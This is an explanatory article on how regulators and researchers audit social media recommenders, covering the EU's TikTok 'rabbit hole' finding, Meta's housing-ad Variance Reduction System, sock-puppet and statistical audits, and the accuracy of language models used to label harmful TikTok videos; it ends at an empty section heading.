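On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission says that when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, these "rabbit holes" can damage users' mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

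The Commission found fault with both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. It concluded that TikTok's dispersion measures "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). It also found that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less.

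A weighted scoring formula can produce this result. Suppose a recommender gives a weight of 1 to a predicted like, 1 to a predicted long view and −2 to a predicted "not interested". A user who has been watching sad videos late at night is choosing, in effect, between two candidates:

- Sad video: 1 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.60 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.45
- Comedy video: 1 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.38

The sad video ranks first, although the user is half as likely to like it as the comedy video and ten times as likely to ask for fewer videos like it. Without the term for long views, the sad video would score −0.15 and the comedy video 0.08. These weights and probabilities are invented. The Commission has suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal. It also wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

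Removing viewing time as a signal would change the recommender's predictions. A dispersion model leaves those predictions unchanged, so it has to keep breaking up the runs of similar videos they produce. But removing viewing time would address only one cause of these runs. A user who likes every dieting video could still end up with a feed full of them, so a pattern check would still be useful.

The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and brought in psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design to help it assess about 20,000 videos. Officials said that investigators had deliberately chosen videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Their examples included trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". They said the harm came from chains of hundreds or even thousands of similar videos (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users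 in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The mental health experts' task differed from a content moderator's because they had to assess how a sequence of acceptable videos affects a person.

The officials also told journalists that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. They had spent two and a half years building their testing tools, and one said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The Commission is keeping its specific methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents independent researchers from reproducing the tests or finding out how much repetition the Commission considered too much.

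TikTok rejected the findings, telling reporters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted its platform's architecture and commitment to safety. It also said it gave users direct control over what they see. TikTok can now examine the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

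Officials called the case a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, a law the Commission proposed in September 2026. It would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin and other journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Because of the word "solely", a platform might be able to comply by adding a survey question to its formula while still giving viewing time most of the weight. The provision also regulates the recommender's inputs, so a regulator would need to separately check the pattern of recommendations to find out whether children's feeds had become less repetitive.

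### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Patterns can also be harmful across a group of people. An advert for a flat may be lawful, but if the algorithm shows it mostly to white users because it predicts they are more likely to click, Black users miss a chance to rent the flat. Neither checking the advert nor looking at one person's feed would reveal this.

The US government sued Meta over this problem on 21 June 2022. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who received housing adverts, in violation of the Fair Housing Act. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. Meta later voluntarily extended the system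 to adverts for jobs and credit.

The system compares the people who see an advert with the people who could have seen it, and then corrects the difference. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. **Estimate the eligible audience's make-up.** The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert on Meta in the past 30 days. Meta calculates each group's share of all the adverts shown to these people, so those who see more adverts count for more. It takes gender from what users report and estimates race from their surname and zip code.
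2. **Measure the actual audience.** Once the advert is running, Meta calculates the share of its impressions that went to each group. An impression is one showing of an advert to one person.
3. **Compare the two.** Meta adds up the differences between the groups' shares, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total. It calls the result "variance", although this isn't the variance of statistics textbooks. It is roughly the fraction of impressions that would have to move to another group for the two audiences to match.
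4. **Adjust delivery and repeat.** The system raises or lowers the advert's bids so that it reaches more people from the groups it has been missing. It then measures the audience again.

The table shows how the numbers might change for a hypothetical advert.

| Group | Eligible audience | First measurement | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 62% | 54% |
| African American | 20% | 12% | 17% |
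| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Other | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| **Variance** | | **12%** | **4%** |

The first variance is (12 + 8 + 3 + 1) / 2 = 12%. After the adjustment, it is (4 + 3 + 0 + 1) / 2 = 4%.

Meta makes the adjustment in the auction that decides which advert a person sees. Each advert's total value is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a quality score. Suppose a housing advert has a bid of 2.00, an estimated response rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.010. Its total value is 0.050, so it loses to a rival at 0.055. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total value rises to 0.058 and the advert wins.

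The part of the system that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid doesn't receive the person's race or gender. No human reviews its decisions, which it bases on a numerical summary of the person and on the latest variance measurement. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to help.

### The targets and the outside reviewer

The human judgement came earlier, when Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets in January 2023. The targets specify the percentage of housing adverts that must stay within each limit over a four-month period:

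| Limit on variance | Adverts with at least 1,000 impressions | Adverts with at least 300 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

For example, at least 81% of the adverts with 1,000 or more impressions must have a race variance of no more than 10%. The targets don't limit the race variance of the other 19%.

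Errors in the estimates of race could make an advert look more balanced than it is. Suppose there are only two groups, and Meta's method recognises 80% of the people in one but wrongly places 5% of the other group in it. If these error rates are the same for the eligible and actual audiences, the measured gap between the audiences will be only 75% of the true gap. An advert with a true variance of 12% would appear to have a variance of 9% and pass the 10% limit.

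The settlement also required an outside reviewer. Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse, the Justice Department agreed, and Meta pays for the work. Guidehouse published five reports between June 2023 and October 2024 and updated the last one in December 2024.

For each review, Meta sends Guidehouse a table of housing adverts with the number of impressions for each group and Meta's own variance figures. Guidehouse recalculates the variances, works out how many adverts fall within each limit and compares the results with the targets. This can catch an arithmetic error or a missed target. But Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data and doesn't run test adverts, so it can do little to check whether the impressions in the table are right. It also receives no information about costs.

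### An independent test of Meta's system

Imana and colleagues examined both the settlement and the system without Meta's help. They bought ordinary adverts and ran each one twice, once with the Variance Reduction System and once without it. They switched the system on by declaring an advert to be about housing when it was for something else, such as a hair product, golf or a university. They couldn't run real housing adverts without the system, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them.

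The researchers tested each of six adverts for race and gender on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and gender, and had equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

The system did what the settlement required. Without it, race variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs that tested for race. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

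The researchers couldn't see the make-up of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the adverts that had the system switched on. This estimate assumes that the system works as intended, so it may make those adverts look closer to the target than they are. The change in delivery is easier to trust. Without the system, about 60–65% of the hair product advert's impressions went to Black users, and with it the figure was 43–44% on all three audiences.

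On average, the system also reduced the number of people adverts reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product advert, the gap between the two groups narrowed, but both groups saw less of the advert.

This cost may be avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in every group than one $20 campaign that used Meta's system. Advertisers rarely know their audience's race, but Meta already estimates it and could split the budget for them.

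The researchers also found weaknesses in the targets. The formula counts impressions rather than people, so an advert for a flat would count as perfectly balanced by gender if 100 men saw it once each and one woman saw it 100 times.

The targets also give every advert the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, so Meta could meet them by correcting small campaigns and leaving large ones alone. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political adverts from 2024, chosen because Meta publishes their reach. If a company exempted the largest 19% of those adverts, about 79% of impressions would go uncorrected. The researchers didn't find that Meta had done this, but a review that only counts adverts wouldn't detect it. They recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns, and a variance formula that counts people.

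The system corrected the delivery of job and credit adverts much less than that of housing adverts. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as a job or credit advert, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, much closer to the result without the system than to the result for housing. Variance stayed above the 10% limit. This test used only one advert on three audiences, but the difference was consistent. Meta uses the same system for all three categories, but only the housing adverts had targets that a court could enforce.

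When the Justice Department announced the housing targets, it said that court oversight would continue through 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended the settlement, Meta can now keep, weaken or switch off the system for housing adverts without outside review, as it can for job and credit adverts.

### How the two checks compare

| | TikTok's dispersion models | Meta's system for housing adverts |
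|---|---|---|
| Who set the target | TikTok | Meta and the Justice Department |
| Was the target public? | No, only some of the themes | Yes, including the formula |
| Who checked the result | The European Commission, using secret methods | Guidehouse, using Meta's figures, and later academics using their own adverts |
| What they found | Too little reduction in repetition (preliminary) | Lower variance, but higher costs and fewer people reached |

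Because the formula was public, four academics could use $20 adverts and voter records to test whether Meta's system met its targets, and to show how a company could meet them without helping anyone. The Commission needed two and a half years and legal powers to judge TikTok's models, and other researchers still have no published limit to test those models against. These researchers can use test accounts to measure how repetitive the feed is, but not to check whether the models are doing what TikTok intended.

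The Commission keeps its methods secret because a public target is easier to game. Meta would have known exactly which adverts it could leave uncorrected. But Imana and colleagues could point out that loophole and propose a way to close it only because they could also read the terms.

Some of the difference comes from the problems themselves. Housing law prohibits discrimination, and Meta can compare the people who see each advert with the eligible audience. There is no equally good benchmark for repetition. The average user's feed is a poor one, since anyone with a serious interest in a subject will be far from the average. The user's own past behaviour is worse, because the recommender helped to shape it. A limit on sad or diet-related videos would need evidence about how much viewing is harmful and to whom, and the amount may well be different for a 14-year-old and an adult.

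## Testing the whole recommender with automated accounts and statistical tests

Test accounts, often called sock puppets, let outsiders examine the recommender as a whole without access to the platform's data. If the platform cooperates, an auditor can also run the platform's algorithm directly on made-up users, which allows a more formal statistical test.

### How a test-account audit works

The main alternative to test accounts is to recruit real people and study their feeds. Their behaviour is realistic, but their feeds also reflect years of past activity. If a 60-year-old's feed differs from a 20-year-old's, the cause could be their ages or the different things they click on. With test accounts, the auditor controls both. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of visibility on Twitter, notes that automated accounts can also reveal an algorithm's baseline without the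 influence of a real user's activity.

An audit of this kind usually has five steps:

1. **Build personas.** The auditor decides which kinds of user to imitate and how each should behave. A simple persona might watch any video with a cooking hashtag to the end and skip the rest. A newer method gives a language model a description of the person and lets it choose.
2. **Let the software browse.** Each account opens its feed at set times, often after a first phase in which it watches videos that establish its interests.
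3. **Log what the platform serves.** The software saves each item, along with the time, the feed it appeared in and what the account did.
4. **Label the items.** A classifier or language model sorts them into categories such as "political" or "toxic", and people check a sample.
5. **Compare conditions.** The auditor compares accounts that differ in one respect, or two feeds from the same account.

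The auditor also needs pairs of identical accounts, because even these get different recommendations. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two TikTok accounts that behaved identically. Their feeds were on average only 10% similar, measured by shared hashtags. A difference between two personas is therefore informative only if it is larger than the difference between two copies of the same persona.

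### The amplification ratio

Audits of X often use the amplification ratio, which compares a ranked feed with a chronological one. Huszár and colleagues introduced it in an experiment that Twitter, as X was then called, ran on its own users. Twitter randomly assigned people to one feed or the other, and the researchers compared how likely each group was to see a given set of tweets.

Random assignment is the strongest design for this purpose, but the platform has to be willing to run the experiment. Twitter ran one that showed its algorithm amplified the political right more than the left, but Imana, Korolova and Heidemann point out in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2022) that counting what people saw couldn't establish the source of the bias.

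As a percentage, the ratio is:

Amplification ratio = (share of ranked feed / share of chronological feed − 1) × 100%

If 12% of the posts in the ranked feed are toxic, compared with 8% in the chronological feed, the ratio is (12 / 8 − 1) × 100% = +50%. A ratio of 0% means both feeds have the same share of that content, and a negative ratio means the ranked feed has a smaller share.

The ratio can make a small change look large. An increase from 0.2% to 0.3% is also +50%, but it adds only one post in every 1,000, while the increase from 8% to 12% adds 40. An auditor should therefore report the shares as well as the ratio.

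### A test with 1,120 AI agents on X

Outside researchers can compare two feeds on X by making each test account read both, although they can't assign X's users to different feeds. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,120 accounts from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November.

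The researchers created 14 personas. Each had an age, gender, location, race and level of education based on census data, and one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, from "Faith and Flag Conservatives" to "Progressive Left". They put each description in a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which chose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. In the prompt, they encouraged GPT-4o to engage with at least one in every five posts so that X's algorithm had behaviour to learn from.

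The researchers randomly divided each persona's 80 accounts into four groups of 20. In one group, the profile matched the persona. In each of the others, they changed either the age, gender or location that X could see or infer. GPT-4o received the same prompt in all four groups, so a persona written as a 25-year-old progressive would keep behaving like one even if the profile gave an age of 55. A consistent difference between the groups' feeds would therefore show how X responded to the profile.

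The accounts were scheduled to browse eight times a day, four times in the ranked For You feed and four in the chronological Following feed. Together they recorded over 200,000 exposures, each one a post shown to an account. That is fewer than ten posts a day per account, so X had much less data to base recommendations on than it would for an active user.

The researchers used Detoxify, an open-source classifier, to identify toxic posts, and a language model to label whether each post was political, which way it leaned and whether it was polarising. A post counted as polarising only if it set groups against each other in moral terms, for example by blaming one for the other's suffering. The researchers checked the language model's labels against 200 posts they had labelled by hand.

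The final column of this table is calculated from the first two figures in each row.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification ratio | 95% confidence interval | Implied share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% | 6.1% |
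| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% | 18.5% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% | 5.4% |
| By widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% | −6.1% to +16.7% | 66.7% |

Toxic posts had the highest ratio, but the ranked feed contained only about 1.5 more of them per 100 posts. It contained more than five additional political posts per 100, although their ratio was much lower.

The results also depended on the persona's politics:

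| Type of post | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Polarising | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| By widely followed authors | −11.0% | +38.4% |

Both groups of personas saw more right-leaning posts. If X had simply given people more of what they agreed with, left-leaning personas would have seen more left-leaning posts. Toxic posts increased only for left-leaning personas, as the −4.0% change for the other group could easily be due to chance. The differences between the two groups for political and polarising posts were less certain.

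These ratios measure the effect of switching feeds, which includes more than ranking, because only the For You feed shows posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The agents also chose whom to follow from X's own page of suggested accounts, so X's recommendations had already influenced the chronological Following feed, and it isn't a neutral baseline. The timing may matter too, because right-leaning posts could have been unusually popular just after Donald Trump's victory.

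### Why the average effects were close to zero

To test the changes in age, gender and location, Morosini and colleagues took each post type's share of the For You feed and subtracted its share of the Following feed. They didn't use the ratio here because an account's Following feed often had no toxic posts on a given day, so they would have had to divide by zero.

Three changes and six types of post gave 18 average effects to test. Only two were statistically significant at the 5% level. The increase in toxic posts was 0.8 percentage points larger for accounts that appeared older, and the increase in polarising posts was 1.6 points smaller for accounts that appeared to be in a more urban area. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18 tests, and neither effect remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

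The results for individual personas were different. Of 252 effects, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The researchers also tested whether all the persona-level effects could be zero for each of the six types of post, and they rejected that possibility for every type.

Effects on different personas can cancel out in the average. For example, a man's name might raise the share of left-leaning posts by three points for one persona and lower it by three for another. The average effect would be zero, although the name changed X's recommendations for both personas. In the study, this pattern was clearest for left-leaning posts, where none of the three average effects was significant but seven persona-level effects were.

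With only 20 accounts in each group, the study can't reliably identify which personas X treated differently, and Morosini and colleagues call this part exploratory. The results still give auditors a good reason to plan for subgroups in advance, because an audit that reports only averages could miss discrimination against some users.

### Two audits of TikTok

An auditor can also test how easily a user's actions steer the feed towards a particular theme. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that would learn to steer TikTok's feed by trial and error, receiving a higher reward the closer the next video came to a chosen topic and mood. Learning this way would have taken thousands of videos per topic, so the researchers tested a simpler version that liked videos its classifier labelled as a match and skipped the rest.

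When the program liked sad videos about mental health, TikTok showed it about twice as many of them as it showed a control account that skipped everything. Liking sad videos regardless of topic made no clear difference, which suggests that TikTok responded more to topic than to mood. But each experiment used one account and as few as 150 videos, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The same classifier also chose which videos to like and counted the results, so its mistakes would affect both the likes and the counts.

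In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 68 accounts, which saw more than 80,000 different videos. In one part, groups of eight accounts first watched videos on a single polarising topic. For the next 15 days, they watched and liked any videos that matched their topic and views, and any about cooking, the neutral comparison.

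TikTok showed the US politics group 5,117 videos on its topic, the flat-earth group 735, the vaccination group 126 and the climate change group six. Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds of every group except the politics group. TikTok may limit topics that attract misinformation, or cooking videos may be more popular. The researchers doubt that popularity fully explains the pattern, because vaccination hashtags were about as popular as political ones.

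Four more accounts watched both sides of US politics, and TikTok showed them more videos opposing right-wing politics than supporting it. Earlier audits found that TikTok favoured right-leaning videos. The platform may have changed, but the new result comes from a few accounts in January 2026 and could also reflect the news at the time.

### How an auditor's choices affect the result

Audits of YouTube have also disagreed, with some finding that it steers people towards popular, mainstream videos and others that it leads them to niche and extreme ones. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) investigated whether the audit methods could explain the disagreement by running side-by-side audits that differed in only one methodological choice.

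The test accounts watched 32 training videos, then a single "seed" video, and then followed YouTube's recommendations for ten steps. One set of training videos came from fringe communities, such as believers in a flat earth, and averaged 25,000 views. The other covered the same topics but averaged 5.9 million views.

Swapping all 32 training videos changed the average popularity of the recommendations by 0.8 million or 1.8 million views, depending on the seed (the most recent video). Swapping only the seed changed it by 1.5 million or 2.9 million, depending on the training videos. The seed therefore had more influence on average popularity than the 32 videos before it.

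The number of steps also made a large difference. Recommendations that appeared right after the seed averaged 13.7 million views, while those at the tenth step averaged 6.0 million and came from a narrower range of channels. An auditor might therefore conclude that YouTube favours mainstream videos or that it leads people away from them, depending on whether the audit stopped after one step or ten.

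Some shortcuts had no statistically significant effect, including staying logged out and watching only part of each training video. If these shortcuts don't change the results, audits could be much cheaper. But Chandio and colleagues ran each setting only four times, so they could have missed a substantial difference. When they compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, the confidence interval for the effect on popularity ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views.

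An auditing shortcut that works on one platform may not work on another. Mosnar and colleagues found that on TikTok, the time spent watching a video influenced later recommendations most.

### Repeating an audit years later

That finding came from an attempt to repeat earlier TikTok audits, one of them more than three and a half years old. The attempt took about nine person-months. The code for one study was missing essential parts, and the code for another was no longer available. About one video in four on TikTok was now an advert, and the structure of its web pages changed several times during the new audit. One of the original personas had been interested in a sports event that was long over.

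In the earlier audits, following a creator affected recommendations most, while watching and liking had smaller, roughly equal effects. In the new audit, watching had the largest effect. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, or following may have seemed less important because TikTok hadn't recorded most of the follows. Mosnar and colleagues used EU privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts, and found that the viewing histories were almost complete but most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gaps.

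The choice of similarity measure also affected the results. If two videos share two of their ten hashtags, they are 20% similar under a strict measure but 100% similar under a lenient one that treats any match as full similarity. Under the strict measure, feeds from different countries were usually far less similar than feeds from identical accounts in the US. The gap was much smaller under the lenient measure, with about 65% similarity between countries and 80–90% between the identical US accounts.

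A regulator needs a repeatable test to find out whether a platform has fixed a problem. Without one, an apparent improvement might only reflect a change in which videos are popular that month. Platforms can make an audit impossible to repeat. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, test-account studies of YouTube became common because its programming interface made them possible, but YouTube has since removed the functions they needed.

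Even a repeatable audit measures what happens to artificial users. An account that watches every cat video to the end isn't much like a person, since most people leave most TikTok videos unfinished. Accounts run by language models can behave in more varied ways, but may not react as the people they imitate would. This difference matters less when an auditor compares accounts with the same prompt and different profiles, because any bias in the model should affect them all equally. It matters more for the amplification ratios on X, because GPT-4o's likes and follows helped shape the feeds.

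Test accounts are also usually new, and recommenders may experiment more with new users than with people they have years of data on. An audit with test accounts can show that a certain pattern of behaviour leads to a feed full of sad videos, but finding out how many people have a feed like that requires data from real users.

### Testing the algorithm directly

Auditors could avoid many of these problems if the platform let them submit a made-up user to its algorithm and returned the feed that user would see. Researchers call this black-box access because the auditors still can't see the code.

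*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) presents a test for rules that require an algorithm to treat two users similarly. For instance, a regulator might require that the medical articles users see about COVID-19 not depend on whether they lean left or right. The auditor would submit pairs of made-up users who differ only in their politics and compare each pair's feeds.

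The test treats each feed as a random sample of content and estimates what kind of algorithm would produce it. If the estimates for the two feeds are too far apart, the platform fails. In the simplest case, each article has one score and the auditor knows the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The platform then fails if:

(difference between the feeds' averages)² / (standard deviation)² ≥ (2 / m) × c

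Here m is the number of articles in each feed, and c depends on the false alarm rate the auditor will accept. For a rate of 5%, c is 3.84.

For example, the score could measure how strongly an article supports vaccination, with a standard deviation of 1. One user's 100 articles average 0.50 and the other's average 0.10. The left side of the formula is 0.40² = 0.16 and the limit is (2 / 100) × 3.84 = 0.077, so the platform fails. If the averages were 0.30 and 0.10, the left side would be 0.04 and the platform would pass. With 400 articles in each feed, the limit would drop to 0.019 and the platform would fail even with this smaller gap.

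If the feeds are long enough, a platform that treats both users alike will fail the test no more than 5% of the time, so a failure is good evidence that the platform broke the rule. A pass is harder to interpret, but Cen and Shah argue that it means the feeds have limited influence. Even a very gullible person's later decisions would give little indication of which feed they had read. The auditor can reach this conclusion without observing anyone's decisions, but only if the statistical model describes the feed well. The model assumes, for example, that the platform selects each post independently. Instagram's rule against showing two posts in a row by the same author breaks that assumption.

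The 5% limit also applies to each pair separately. If the auditor tested 100 independent pairs, a platform that followed the rule would almost certainly fail at least one. The auditor would have to set a much lower false alarm rate for each pair or allow a certain number of failures.

A platform could also pass by making its feeds more varied. If the standard deviation in the example were 2 instead of 1, the left side would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 and the platform would pass, even though the averages would be just as far apart. Cen and Shah see this as an advantage because it encourages platforms to show people a wider range of views. But the test only measures similarity, so a platform could pass by giving both users equally bad medical advice.

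### Comparing a feed with what the user chose

In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) adapted the test to compare a person's feed with a baseline based on that person's own choices. The baseline could be posts from accounts the person follows, either listed chronologically or selected at random. The auditor submits the same made-up user to both the recommender and the baseline algorithm, then tests whether the two feeds differ too much.

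A pass means the test couldn't confidently distinguish the recommended feed from the baseline. Under assumptions like those described earlier, the recommender should influence the person's decisions little more than the baseline would. It can still choose different posts, as long as their overall effect is similar.

This approach doesn't require a government to define harmful content. Cen and colleagues argue that it would therefore be compatible with US free speech protections and with Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. But they acknowledge that someone who follows conspiracy theorists will have a baseline full of conspiracy theories, so a recommender that shows them more conspiracy theories can pass the test. The test would also be hard to apply to new TikTok users, who don't follow anyone yet.

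### Sharing relevance scores

Imana and colleagues propose testing the recommender's predictions instead of its finished feeds. They had in mind laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to platform data but doesn't specify a technical method.

In the main example, the auditor submits a job advert and a list of real users whose gender and qualifications the auditor knows. The users could be volunteers or a sample supplied by the platform. The platform calculates how relevant the advert is to each person and groups the scores into bands. It adds a small amount of random noise to the number of people in each band and sends the auditor only these noisy totals. The auditor then compares the results for qualified men and qualified women.

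Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 380 of the men and 300 of the women are in the highest band. After adding noise, the platform might report 379 and 302. The reported gap would be 7.7 percentage points instead of 8, and the platform would still fail if the auditor's limit were 5 points.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from the results. The auditor typically needs about four times as many people to reach the same statistical confidence as without noise, and never more than 6.34 times as many. Each further query about the same people reveals a little more about them, so the auditor can make only a limited number.

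This method could help locate the source of a bias, which Twitter's experiment couldn't do. Who sees an advert depends on competition from other advertisers and how often people use the platform, but a gap in the relevance scores comes from the recommender's predictions. The method doesn't cover later stages, however, so filters or re-ordering could still widen or close the gap.

It also relies on the platform to test the algorithm it really uses and report the scores truthfully. Imana and colleagues expect legal penalties to discourage cheating, and point to the consequences Volkswagen faced for breaking emissions rules. But Volkswagen's cars had passed official tests for years before anyone caught the company. Auditors could use test accounts to check separately whether people's feeds match the scores the platform reports.

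### Deciding what to measure

People have to make several decisions before these tests can begin. Morosini and colleagues had to define what makes a post polarising before they could count polarising posts. In the job advert example, somebody has to decide who is qualified and how large a gap is acceptable. Cen and colleagues let whoever applies their framework choose the users, the strictness of the test and the statistical model.

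*Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, began with a concern among Kyrgyz users that YouTube was steering their children towards non-Indigenous content. The researchers turned this into two questions that test accounts could help answer, so they didn't have to monitor real children. They asked what YouTube shows new users across the country and what its search algorithm prioritises. People must decide what counts as Indigenous before test accounts can measure how much non-Indigenous content YouTube recommends.

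## What automated checkers can and cannot judge about content

Most of the checks described so far rely on a classifier or language model to label posts, for example as toxic or sad. The labelling can go wrong for three reasons:

- The checker misreads the post, although everything it needs is there.
- The deciding facts are somewhere else. They may concern the speaker, the audience or a local event.
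- Informed people who have all the facts disagree about the answer.

Satire, quoted hate speech, reclaimed slurs and medical nudity can each cause all three problems:

| | The checker misreads it | The facts are elsewhere | People disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | It takes an obvious exaggeration literally | The post parodies a speech that the checker hasn't seen | Is a cruel joke acceptable if its target is powerful? |
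| Quoted hate speech | It overlooks "he shouted this at me" | The words are a politician's, but the post doesn't mention that | Should people repeat a slur in order to condemn it? |
| Reclaimed slurs | It reacts to the word and ignores a friendly sentence | The speaker belongs to the group that the slur insults | Should anyone use the word, even within the group? |
| Medical nudity | It overlooks the words "breast cancer" | The patient never agreed to publication | Should a platform ban female nipples at all? |

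A better model should misinterpret fewer posts, and more context can supply missing facts. Neither helps when people disagree about how to judge a post, because there is no agreed answer for the checker to match.

### Four models and 300 TikTok videos

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) measured how much harmful content TikTok shows to people of different ages and tested whether a language model could do the labelling. They ran 36 test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the accounts collected 36,971 different videos.

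The researchers first tested four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral Large 3) on 300 of these videos, 100 from each country. Two native speakers per country labelled the videos independently, using 13 categories of harm based on TikTok's rules, and then settled their disagreements together. Each model received the same categories in its prompt.

Gemini agreed best with the final labels, but the result depended heavily on what it received:

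| Gemini's input | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Caption and transcript only | 0.17 |
| The whole video, without the caption | 0.38 |
| Eight still frames, caption and transcript | 0.42 |

The pictures clearly matter. The evidence that still frames work better than video is weaker, because only the frames came with a caption. No other model had a kappa above 0.29 with any input.

When given the frames, Gemini gave a usable verdict on 290 videos. The annotators had labelled 100 of these harmful, and Gemini found 52 of them. It also flagged 24 that the annotators considered harmless, so its precision was 68% and its recall 52%. For the 52 videos that both considered harmful, Gemini chose the annotators' main category only 15 times (29%), and it matched either their first or second choice 28 times. Most of the mismatches were between neighbouring categories, such as nudity and sexually suggestive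 content, but these would still cause problems for a platform that removes videos in one category and age-restricts those in another.

The human annotators also found the task difficult. The two annotators in each country agreed on 80.3% of the videos before they reconciled their labels, with a kappa of 0.54.

| | Kappa between the two annotators | Kappa between Gemini and the final labels |
|---|---|---|
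| France | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Italy | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Sweden | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| All | 0.54 | 0.42 |

In each country, Gemini's kappa was about 70% of the annotators'. Saffari and Pierri conclude that the differences between countries mostly reflect how much the annotators disagreed, rather than Gemini's performance on each country's videos.

The table's two columns measure different things, and they probably make Gemini look closer to a human annotator than it is. The annotators disagreed on 59 videos and settled each one in favour of one of them, so on average an annotator's original label matched the final label about 90% of the time, compared with 75% for Gemini. This comparison favours the annotators because they chose the final labels themselves, so the real gap is probably smaller than 15 points but larger than the table suggests. On those 59 videos, a Gemini label counted as a mistake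 may simply match the label that one annotator originally chose and later gave up.

Saffari and Pierri then used Gemini to label about 5,200 videos from the full collection. For accounts that only scrolled, Gemini flagged the largest share of videos as harmful in Italy at every age, peaking at 48.6% for the 19-year-olds. It also flagged 35–56% of the videos returned by searches for words such as "casino" or "blood". These rates include Gemini's mistakes, and they were 3–12 percentage points higher when it received whole videos instead of frames. After a rough correction for the errors in each country, the rate for the 40-year-olds was higher in France than in Italy.

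The main attraction of an automated checker is its low cost. About $50 paid for roughly 10,500 usable verdicts, or half a cent each, while the six annotators each spent about five days on 300 videos. But Google's safety filter blocked about 1.1% of the inputs, and it blocked nudity most often. An audit that relies on such a model will tend to undercount the most explicit videos, although here the blocked inputs could have changed the main results by no more than three points.

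### Results with 2026 models

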